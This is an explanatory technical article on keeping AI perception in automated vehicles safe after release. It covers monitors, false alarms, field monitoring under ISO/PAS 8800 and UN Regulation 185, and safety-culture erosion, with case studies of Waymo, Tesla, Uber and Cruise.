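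The minimum should apply to the upper end of the miss rate's 95% interval, not to the measured rate. Suppose the limit is a 10% miss rate and retraining cuts the children's rate from 20% to 8%. If the team tested 200 children, the interval reaches 11.8%, so the network does not pass until tests on more children bring the upper end down to 10%. A rule that forbids only statistically significant gaps gives manufacturers a reason to test fewer children, because very small samples rarely show a significant gap.

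## Keeping a system resilient on the road

A pedestrian detector can pass every release test, with results reported separately for each group of pedestrians, and still be less safe a year later if the traffic, the rules of the road or the camera changes, even though its weights stay the same. Whether anyone then gets hurt depends on the car's resilience.

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, sorts operating conditions into four zones. In the first, the network works as its developers intended. In the second, it copes with mild disturbances, as the stop-sign network does in haze up to 0.5. In the third, the network is no longer good enough, but monitors and fallbacks keep the vehicle safe. In the fourth, the system fails. Resilience is about the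 third zone, which needs its own evidence because testing the network alone can't show what happens there.

### How an unchanged model becomes less safe

Distribution shift, a change in the inputs that reach the model, can raise the miss rate by itself. The network that misses about 0.7% of stop signs when 2% of approaches are foggy would miss about 1.5% if the cars were resold in a coastal area where 10% of approaches are foggy. Shift can also introduce objects that were not in the training images, such as a new type of electric scooter.

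With concept drift, the input stays the same but the right answer changes. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most street-lit roads from 30 to 20 mph. A network that had learned to read "street lamps, no signs" as 30 mph then gave the wrong limit for images that looked the same as before. Retraining helps only if somebody corrects the labels first, because replaying stored images with their old labels would preserve the mistake.

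Sensors also degrade. If a workshop replaces a windscreen and leaves the camera behind it turned by one degree, a sign 80 m away appears 1.4 m to one side of its true position, which breaks the 1.2 m location requirement in Hawkins's example. According to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), ordinary periodic inspections do not suit such complex systems, and methods for assessing their safety in use are still mostly at the concept stage.

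The fourth problem is a backup that shares the weakness of the system it backs up. If a car's second front camera looks through the same patch of windscreen as the first, one smear of road salt blocks the view of both, and nobody notices this weakness while the windscreen is clean.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, measures how far a new input lies from the training data and raises an alarm above a set limit. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for quantities that normally rise and fall together. For two quantities *x* and *y*, each counted in standard deviations from its training average, with correlation *ρ*, the formula is:

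distance² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

If brightness and contrast have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, an image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An equally bright image with contrast two standard deviations below average, as in white fog, has a distance of 6.3. A limit of 4 would flag only the foggy image, whereas a detector that checked brightness and contrast separately would treat the two images alike. Real detectors often apply such measures to hundreds of values from inside the network.

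Scholz and colleagues compared four detectors on a small network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. They disturbed the inputs with noise, constant offsets, delays and other faults. The Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting delays, a histogram-based method was best at offsets, and a simplified distance was best at noise, but none fully met the requirements for these faults. All four missed some brief faults, which did no harm because the network tolerated them. The ranking may not carry over to camera images, which are much more complex than motor currents, but a team should still test its detector against each disturbance separately.

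The detector can flag harmless inputs and miss dangerous ones, because it measures only how unfamiliar they are. A bright pink van may trigger it even though the network handles the van correctly. The network may miss a stop sign behind a branch without triggering the detector, because the scene looks ordinary. The Welsh street would never trigger it, because the street's appearance had not changed.

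### Uncertainty estimates

Another kind of monitor estimates how much to trust the network's output. The simplest uses the confidence score on each bounding box. Engineers can also train several networks from different starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If five networks score the same box between 0.88 and 0.92, there is more reason to trust it than if their scores range from 0.2 to 0.9.

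Calibration on test images does not guarantee calibration on the road. Boxes with a score of 0.8 may be right 80% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. Networks trained on the same images can also produce the same wrong answer. Confidence scores are least useful for missed signs, the most important failure here, because when the network draws no box around a sign, there is no score to check.

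### Independent checks

An independent monitor checks the network's output against a rule that does not depend on the network's training. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a pedestrian detector in the Carla simulator. Their rule required the detector's confidence score for any pedestrian within 30 m ahead to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

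The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those. In one run, the car turned into low sun and the network stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area. In the two runs it missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor's rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians.

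The result of 29 out of 31 is less general than it appears. Yang and Wang counted failures by the same requirement that the monitor enforced, so the experiment provides little evidence about pedestrians whom the network never detects. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs, and a car that braked without reason that often would be unacceptable.

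### Redundant channels

A redundant channel does the same job by other means, for example with a second computer or a radar that measures distance when the camera cannot. Redundancy helps much less if one cause, such as heavy spray, can disable several channels at once, as in BMW's example with a camera, lidar and radar.

Engineers should therefore look for anything the channels share, including the power supply, the windscreen, the training images, the labelling tool, the map supplier and the mobile network. A backup can also fail unnoticed months before the car needs it, so the car should test it regularly, for instance at every start.

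A human driver is also a redundant channel, but fog may block the driver's view and the camera's at the same moment, and a driver who has not had to act for an hour may take several seconds to respond.

### Reduced operation and a safe stop

Yang and Wang list three ways a car can respond once a monitor has raised an alarm. It can continue on a backup system (fail-operational), continue with reduced performance (fail-degraded), or move to a safe state such as a controlled stop (fail-safe).

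Reduced operation often means driving more slowly. For example, if fog cuts the stop-sign car's detection distance to 15 m, the car has to slow to about 29 km/h. Slowing down works only if the car can estimate its detection distance, and it creates a new danger if traffic behind is moving much faster.

Stopping also carries risk. A car on a motorway is safer on the hard shoulder than in its lane, but it can reach the shoulder only if it can still perceive enough of the road. Designers therefore have the car keep a stopping path ready, based on sensor data from before the failure. GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 change to the draft of UN Regulation No. 185 that replaced a reference to a "minimal risk manoeuvre" with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest description of what stopping achieves.

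Several details remain open. In September 2026, the United Kingdom asked how to define and assess this condition, when the automated mode may be used again, and what manufacturers must record and report, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that a car with too little time to hand control to its user should fall back to such a condition by itself.

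### The false-alarm problem

Monitors have to find rare events among a huge number of normal frames. Take a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous frames and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one frame in 10,000 is dangerous, a million frames give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

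Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct. At 30 frames a second, the car would raise 18 false alarms a minute. It could not brake hard for each one, and a driver warned each time would soon stop paying attention.

The monitor would have to flag only about one normal frame in 10,500 for half its alarms to be correct. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more of the dangerous frames. They usually combine several other measures.

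One way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the monitor flags several frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million, while the monitor would still catch 86% of dangerous three-frame sequences. In practice, the shadow of a bridge can cause false alarms in 20 successive frames, so the improvement is much smaller. Waiting for ten frames also takes a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m.

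Another option is to raise an alarm only when two monitors agree. If both perform as in the example and their errors are independent, about 47% of joint alarms are correct, but the pair misses nearly 10% of dangerous frames, compared with 5% for a single monitor. Two monitors that use the same image will probably share many errors, so requiring them to agree would remove fewer false alarms.

A car can also give an alarm more weight when its wipers are running or a weather service reports fog. In fog, perhaps one frame in 100 is dangerous, so 49% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, provided fog doesn't also increase its false alarms.

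Finally, designers can match the car's response to the strength of the evidence. An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time can justify saving the frame for engineers or easing off the accelerator, but emergency braking needs much stronger evidence. This measure is the most useful of the four because it allows a sensitive monitor without making the car behave erratically.

### Field duties in ISO/PAS 8800

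Monitors in the car deal with the next few seconds, while Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the months and years that follow. According to ISO's contents list for the August 2024 draft, the clause starts with planning for operation, then covers re-evaluation of the assurance argument, technical measures, guidance for safe use, data collection and the evaluation of risks found in the field.

Before release, the team has to decide what the cars will record, because a car can't later supply data it never recorded. For the stop-sign network, the cars could save a short recording whenever the map shows a sign that the network did not find, or a driver brakes for a sign that the car ignored. They should also save a random sample, because otherwise the team will see only the failures it expected when it chose the triggers.

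Risk evaluation then determines how often a problem occurs, what harm it could do and whether the cars can wait for a permanent remedy. Suppose signs appear about a metre out of place in some recordings, and almost all of those recordings come from cars with a replaced windscreen. The right response is to have workshops realign the cameras, not to retrain the system. Until they have done so, the manufacturer may have to switch off the automated mode in those cars.

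The periodic review checks whether the assumptions behind the assurance argument still hold. These might include that 2% of approaches are foggy, that speed limits have not changed and that the fleet has 500 cars. Each assumption should have an owner and a source of data that would show if it had become false. An assessor should ask how often reviews take place and which events trigger an earlier one, such as a new traffic law or the sale of cars in another country.

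### Monitoring and reporting under Regulation No. 185

Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, makes similar work a legal duty for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must continuously monitor performance after deployment and report on it, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The company does the monitoring itself, so reporting gives the approval authority a way to learn of a problem that the company has overlooked or underrated.

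How well this works depends on what counts as reportable. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 that covers monitoring after deployment and how to interpret the rules on failures and safety cases. A proposed change in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives a repair that did not follow the manufacturer's instructions as an example of a maintenance issue. The misaligned camera could count as such an issue, but only if the workshop or the car detects the error and the manufacturer learns of it.

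The parallel global regulation, No. 26, also affects what happens before a report is made. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures, including through fallback, redundancy, diversity of systems or removal of the automated function. The distinction between redundancy and diversity is useful to an assessor because two identical channels are redundant but not diverse.

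The United States already requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Under the current order, they must report the most severe types within five days and less severe ones monthly, according to NHTSA. Crash reports cover harm that has already occurred, so they provide little information about events such as a car almost running a stop sign when no one is coming.

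### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if no vehicle has crashed.

For the stop-sign network, one claim might be that it finds the sign at 50 m or more in at least 99% of approaches. The indicator is the share of late detections, with a threshold of 1%. A system that met the claim would produce 130 or more late detections in 10,000 independent approaches less than once in 300 times. If cars record that many, the team has to correct the system or change the claim. A car can measure late detections itself, because once it reaches a sign, it can calculate how far away the sign was when the network first found it. It needs a map or another source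 to count the signs the network never found.

The European Commission uses the same term more broadly. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, indicators include outcomes, such as crashes, and precursors, such as near misses. Researchers tested two precursors on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). Time to collision did so about 83% of the time (0.832).

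Those scores are good, but crashes are so rare that most warnings from such an indicator would still be false. It is better suited to spotting a trend across a fleet than to judging a single trip. A company could use it alongside UL 4600's kind of indicator, which is also valuable because its link to a claim lets the team see which part of the safety case has failed.

### The San Francisco power cut

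On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. This caution is sensible for one car, but that evening many cars sent requests at the same time.

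Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator its account in a filing of 30 January. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency replied for the city's emergency services in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals; the taxis cope without notable problems for several hours |
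| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a taxi that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests clearly exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled taxi delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped taxis |

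Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Under the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. The cars then drove on by themselves in more than 96% of cases, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

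The perception network seems to have worked, since the cars generally recognised the dark signals. The bottleneck was the human backup. In a hypothetical example, assistants can answer ten requests a minute. Waits are short if six arrive each minute, but if 12 arrive, the queue grows by two every minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 11 minutes to reach an assistant. The stopped cars also create congestion, which can lead to more stops.

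The emergency line was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, taxis blocked public transport, in one case holding up a vehicle for 41 minutes.

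Waymo's 96% figure measures how most stops ended, but not how long they lasted or which streets they blocked. The city could not check the durations or locations because the company had claimed that the detailed data was confidential. A resilience requirement should therefore limit the length of the longest stops as well as the average, and separately count stops that block emergency routes.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. The assumption that an assistant would answer promptly had held for a small fleet and in smaller power cuts. It stopped holding as the fleet grew, and this did not require any change in the model. A periodic review could have found the problem by comparing the number of cars likely to meet dark signals at once with the number of assistants.

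There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same line during an emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the December disruption an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so operators may have to free them in a particular order. Operators would miss that order if they treated each car as an independent case.

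Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that its cars need fewer confirmations. Both measures address the cause of the queue. But the cars must now handle more dark junctions correctly on their own, so the company needs evidence of how they perform there without confirmation. The measures also help little if an earthquake damages the mobile network.

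Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rule-making. San Francisco wants mandatory emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. The city has the stronger argument, because the emergency line's failure does not depend on what caused the stops. The UN's experts may take up the related question of what an automated car must do when it expects remote support and gets none. The United Kingdom has suggested possible new requirements for this, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

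### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

In the second case, a monitor may fail to detect that the system is impaired. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system detects and responds to reduced visibility.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. The agency has identified nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the condition or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions,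 and in each the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Such a monitor is hard to make reliable if it uses the same cameras as the driving software. A dust cloud can hide a stationary car and leave an image that looks like an empty road. Radar would provide additional evidence, since dust and glare affect it much less. It might still not have prevented these crashes, because the car would also have had to respond correctly to the radar signal.

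The timing of the warning matters as much as its accuracy. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² travels about 147 m before stopping. If visibility is 60 m, a warning that comes when the obstacle appears is far too late. The system has to warn when visibility falls, before any obstacle appears. Nearly all such early warnings will be unnecessary, so the false-alarm problem applies fully to them.

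Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla said that limits in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting. Nine is therefore a minimum, and a low count from this source is weak evidence of safety.

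On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The latest published step appears to be a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). In it, NHTSA asks Tesla how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to recognise an obstruction and then issue the warning, and which conditions it cannot recognise. These questions are worth asking about any monitor, and a manufacturer should answer them in its safety case before an authority asks.

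In the letter, the agency also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and for the company's definition of "regressions" in this context. It requests monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so even with full answers, it may find it hard to calculate a crash rate for foggy or dusty roads.

Tesla had until 12 August to respond, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by Electrek. The article also reports that the inquiry covers a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A silent yellow alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a correct warning.

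The agency has raised concerns but has not concluded that the cars have a defect. Electrek reports that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall.

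## Keeping safety processes from eroding

The fog test, the separate score for children and the review of field reports all take staff time, and none adds a feature that a customer would notice. A company can stop any of them without a visible change in its cars, at least for a while.

### How shortcuts become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way safety processes erode in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. After each safe return, engineers and managers came to accept that degree of damage and used the lower standard for their next decision. In Vaughan's account, none of them thought they were breaking the rules. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

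Suppose the stop-sign team skips the fog test to meet a deadline, and then keeps skipping it. If one update in 20 makes the network worse in fog, there is still a 60% chance that ten untested updates include no bad ones. Even a bad update does no harm until a car meets crossing traffic at a foggy junction. After a year, the team can cite its experience as proof that the test was unnecessary.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the pressures that erode safety processes. He pictured daily work as moving within three boundaries: beyond the first, the company runs out of money; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can do; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, so practice drifts towards the accident boundary. Managers and staff notice costs and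 workload every week, but they may not learn where the accident boundary is until an accident happens.

The two theories suggest different remedies. A team can counter normalisation by giving every exception a reason and an expiry date, so that the original standard stays in force. Countering the pressure Rasmussen describes means reducing the effort of following the rules, which a reminder doesn't do. For example, if the fog test runs automatically overnight, nobody saves time by skipping it.

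### What is different about learned components

Safety processes also erode in companies that build brakes or aircraft, but learned components add further problems, starting with the pace of releases. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, cites earlier research in which updating a safety case for a single bug fix took two weeks or more. At two weeks per update, a team that releases weekly and updates the case for one release at a time would be 13 releases behind after half a year. Most teams would combine several releases in one update, but then some cars run a network that the safety case does not yet describe.

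A test set becomes less reliable as a team reuses it. A network that loses one foggy sign in 200 has a 5% chance of passing the test of 600 approaches. If the team tries ten such networks, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The test report for that network looks the same as one from a first attempt. An assessor therefore needs to know how many networks the team has tested on the recordings and when it last replaced the recordings.

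Responsibility for data is easy to lose track of. One company may film the images and another label them, while a team at the carmaker decides which to keep. If the labelling company starts drawing boxes around only the visible part of half-hidden signs, the change does not go through code review because no code has changed. The carmaker and its supplier may each assume that the other checks the labels. Every dataset should have one named owner who approves changes to the labelling instructions and can stop a team from using the data.

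### What the rules require

Part 2 of ISO 26262, the functional safety series, covers management. Its 2018 edition requires a company to create and sustain a safety culture, and an annex lists signs of a good and a poor one. Signs of a poor culture include rewarding cost and schedule above safety, and decisions that nobody can trace to a responsible person. Part 2 also requires independent reviews, audits and assessments. For the most serious hazards, the assessor must be independent of the development team in management, resources and authority over the release, which rules out an assessor whose budget the project manager controls.

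Clause 7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety management. According to Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, the company has to define the AI safety lifecycle and its activities, and write a safety plan. In the clause's example lifecycle, the team returns to earlier steps whenever the assurance argument no longer holds. Clauses 7 to 15 contain 49 mandatory requirements, and each clause ends with a list of documents to produce. The safety plan matters most for erosion because an auditor can compare practice with it. For example, if the plan calls for a fog test before every release, somebody has to explain why a test is missing.

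Both documents are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 185, once in force, will make an audited safety management system compulsory for automated driving. The regulation relies heavily on these audits because it has few fixed tests with pass marks.

A guidance document accompanies the two UN texts. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a table that places explanations and examples beside the legal wording, including the wording on safety management. The November 2026 version is also meant to help authorities and inspection bodies in different countries apply the rules consistently. According to the summary of the May draft on GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance introduces no new obligations. An auditor can therefore use its examples to ask better questions, but cannot fail a manufacturer just for departing from them.

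### What an auditor can and cannot see

Auditors can use documents, logs and interviews to establish whether a review took place before the release, who signed it and whether that person had a stake in the result. They cannot easily tell whether the reviewer read the analysis before signing, or whether an engineer dropped an objection after talking to a manager.

Auditing only a sample of releases can also miss skipped tests. Suppose a company made 200 releases and skipped the fog test in ten. An auditor who examines 20 releases at random has about one chance in three of finding none of the ten. A search of the complete release log would find them all if the test system writes the log automatically. One proposal to the UN's AI group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, names automated audits by AI as a possible practice. These would suit such a search because software can check every release, but they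 would not find anything that nobody recorded. The same set of proposals would have manufacturers re-evaluate the safety argument whenever they detect drift.

Audits also depend on the auditor's competence. Regulation No. 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities, and in January 2026 Switzerland asked whether these also apply to authorities that accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that recognise an approval therefore rely on the competence of the authority that granted it.

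### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 72 km/h. Its system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

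The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, a collision was unavoidable, and the system was designed not to brake hard when doing so could only reduce the severity of a crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact, which occurred at about 63 km/h. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

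Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When the British research centre Thatcham Research recreated the crash using a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the original crash, Uber solved the interference by changing the frequency of its own radars.

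The company had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. One person had watched the road while another took notes on a laptop. A new tablet made the notes simpler, and using one operator per car let Uber run more cars. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one person to supervise an unfinished system that relied on her in an emergency. Nobody at Uber worked solely on assessing the combined risk. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

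The NTSB uses a four-part model of safety management that comes from aviation. Uber had weaknesses in every part.

| Part | Purpose | At Uber before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets methods and responsibilities | No formal safety plan; drug tests required but carried out only sporadically |
| Risk management | Decides which protections are needed | Removed protections without fully replacing them |
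| Safety assurance | Checks that the protections work | Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos |
| Safety promotion | Trains and informs staff | Rules on phones were part of a general booklet |

Uber's neglect of the operator's videos is the most instructive failure. She spent nearly a third of her last trip looking down, and on an earlier pass through the same stretch of road she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She had completed the route 73 times. People are poor at supervising a machine that seldom fails, an effect known as automation complacency, so Uber should have expected lapses like hers. Yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked her videos, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

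Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. But it recorded only the checks that found a violation, so the 18 cases could have come from 20 checks or 2,000. To know whether its rules work, a company also needs to record the checks that find no violation.

Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor rear-end collisions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety data from the companies testing there.

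The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak supervision and the pedestrian's decision to cross while impaired. The board's chairman called the actions of the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", quoted in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

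This was only partly erosion. Uber had given up the second operator and the factory braking, but its self-driving unit, founded in 2015, had never had a safety department. An auditor who looks only for decline would not notice that a protection had never existed. After the crash, Uber set up an independent safety department and expected a full safety management system to take four to five years.

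### Cruise's crash and its disclosures

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h. To avoid her, it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent, an engineering firm, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

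The taxi then pulled forward about six metres with the woman underneath because, according to Cruise, it had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld cite a 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco, evidently this one, as an example of an AI-specific insufficiency, because the technical investigation found no failure of hardware or software.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company told the authorities. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's transport regulator, gives this sequence:

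| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:29 | The crash |
| 00:16 | Staff draft a statement for reporters that the taxi stopped immediately after the impact; they do not yet know about the dragging |
| 02:14 | The full video becomes available, but no alert goes out |
| 03:45 | A director posts in the company chat that the taxi moved on after the impact, and confirms that the pedestrian seems to have been underneath |
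| 06:28 | A link to the full video appears in the chat |
| Later on 3 October | Staff brief the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's vehicle department without pointing out the dragging |

More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before those briefings. The presenters meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise showed reporters a shorter video and did not correct its account after learning more. Its leaders were preoccupied with proving that the Nissan had caused the accident, which was true but incomplete. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

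Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. The firm called the company's approach to disclosure "passive" and "nontransparent" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Cruise had a written procedure for its most serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff "aborted" it that night because it took too much manual work, and the investigators found other facts that seemed to support this. This account closely fits Rasmussen's theory. A company can find such a weakness before a real incident by running a drill at night with key people absent. The procedure should also require a written summary of everything the car did, including what it did after the impact, so that disclosure does not depend on a video link.

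The law firm conducted the investigation for its clients, Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and left Cruise's safety processes to engineering experts. The investigation is good evidence of how Cruise reported one accident, but it cannot show whether Cruise's engineering standards had declined beforehand.

### How engineers see ISO/PAS 8800

Neither company could have used ISO/PAS 8800, which came out in 2024. To find out how the industry applies it now, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 people, mostly safety engineers and researchers, with an average of 21 years' experience. They then wrote guidance on where AI tools could help with the specification and had six other practitioners assess the guidance.

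Some of the first group knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies generally had no established way of applying it. The interviewees explained that no law requires companies to use it, and that a company that adapts its processes to the 2024 text will have to change them again when the text changes. One participant called the relationship between standards and industry a "chicken and egg thing".

Interview participants also described how shortcuts arise. Some requirements fit software badly, such as the requirement to list every way a component can fail, because a program may have millions. In some teams, the safety group analyses the hazards only after developers have written the program, when the analysis can do little except justify the design. One participant said "nobody does that" about companies that claim to follow ISO 26262, and also said that auditors are usually reasonable and accept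 evidence that a team is "doing some job".

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld conclude that such leniency defeats the purpose of an audit. The worry is fair, but one participant's remark is weak evidence about auditors in general. Strictness can also do harm, because an auditor who insists on an impossible analysis will receive a made-up one. It would be better to agree openly on a smaller analysis and record what it leaves out.

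Several participants said safety has to start with senior management. One warned that trying to introduce quality from below almost always burns people out. This matches the Uber case, where a supervisor could have watched more videos but could not have brought back the second operator.

The study recommends offering fewer vehicle variants to reduce the testing burden, and having the team check its conformity at fixed points in each development cycle. It offers only weak evidence for its suggestion that planning carries the heaviest compliance workload, since planning scored 12 on a scale the authors devised and the next four phases each scored 11.

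Two-thirds of the first group and half of the second worked in Sweden, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Most participants had no practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, and much of what they said was about ISO 26262. The researchers observed no development work and inspected no compliance documents. Participants whose job is to argue that a product complies may also have understated the problems. The interviews are therefore better evidence that these shortcuts exist than of how common they are.

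### AI tools in safety work

The six practitioners in the second round considered how much AI could help with five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, and how much of the work it could take over. The table gives the final ratings.

| Clause | Work | Help from AI | Acceptable automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management and planning | High | Medium |
| 8 | Assurance argument | High | Medium |
| 9 | Safety requirements | Medium | Low |
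| 11 | Data | High | High |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Medium | High for verification, medium for validation |

Software can check thousands of labels or compare test results with a pass mark, but deciding what the car must never do requires judgement about the world. Participants mostly used AI tools to improve their wording and look things up. They saw more promise in having the tools collect safety-case evidence, which engineers now gather by hand from many places. One pointed out that people already copy text from old projects, which may be more dangerous than giving an AI tool the right context.

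None of the six accepted full automation, mainly because nobody can hold an AI system legally accountable. They also distrusted the quality of the output. A safety engineer described asking for a complete hazard analysis and getting one in which every sentence read well but the technical content could be wrong.

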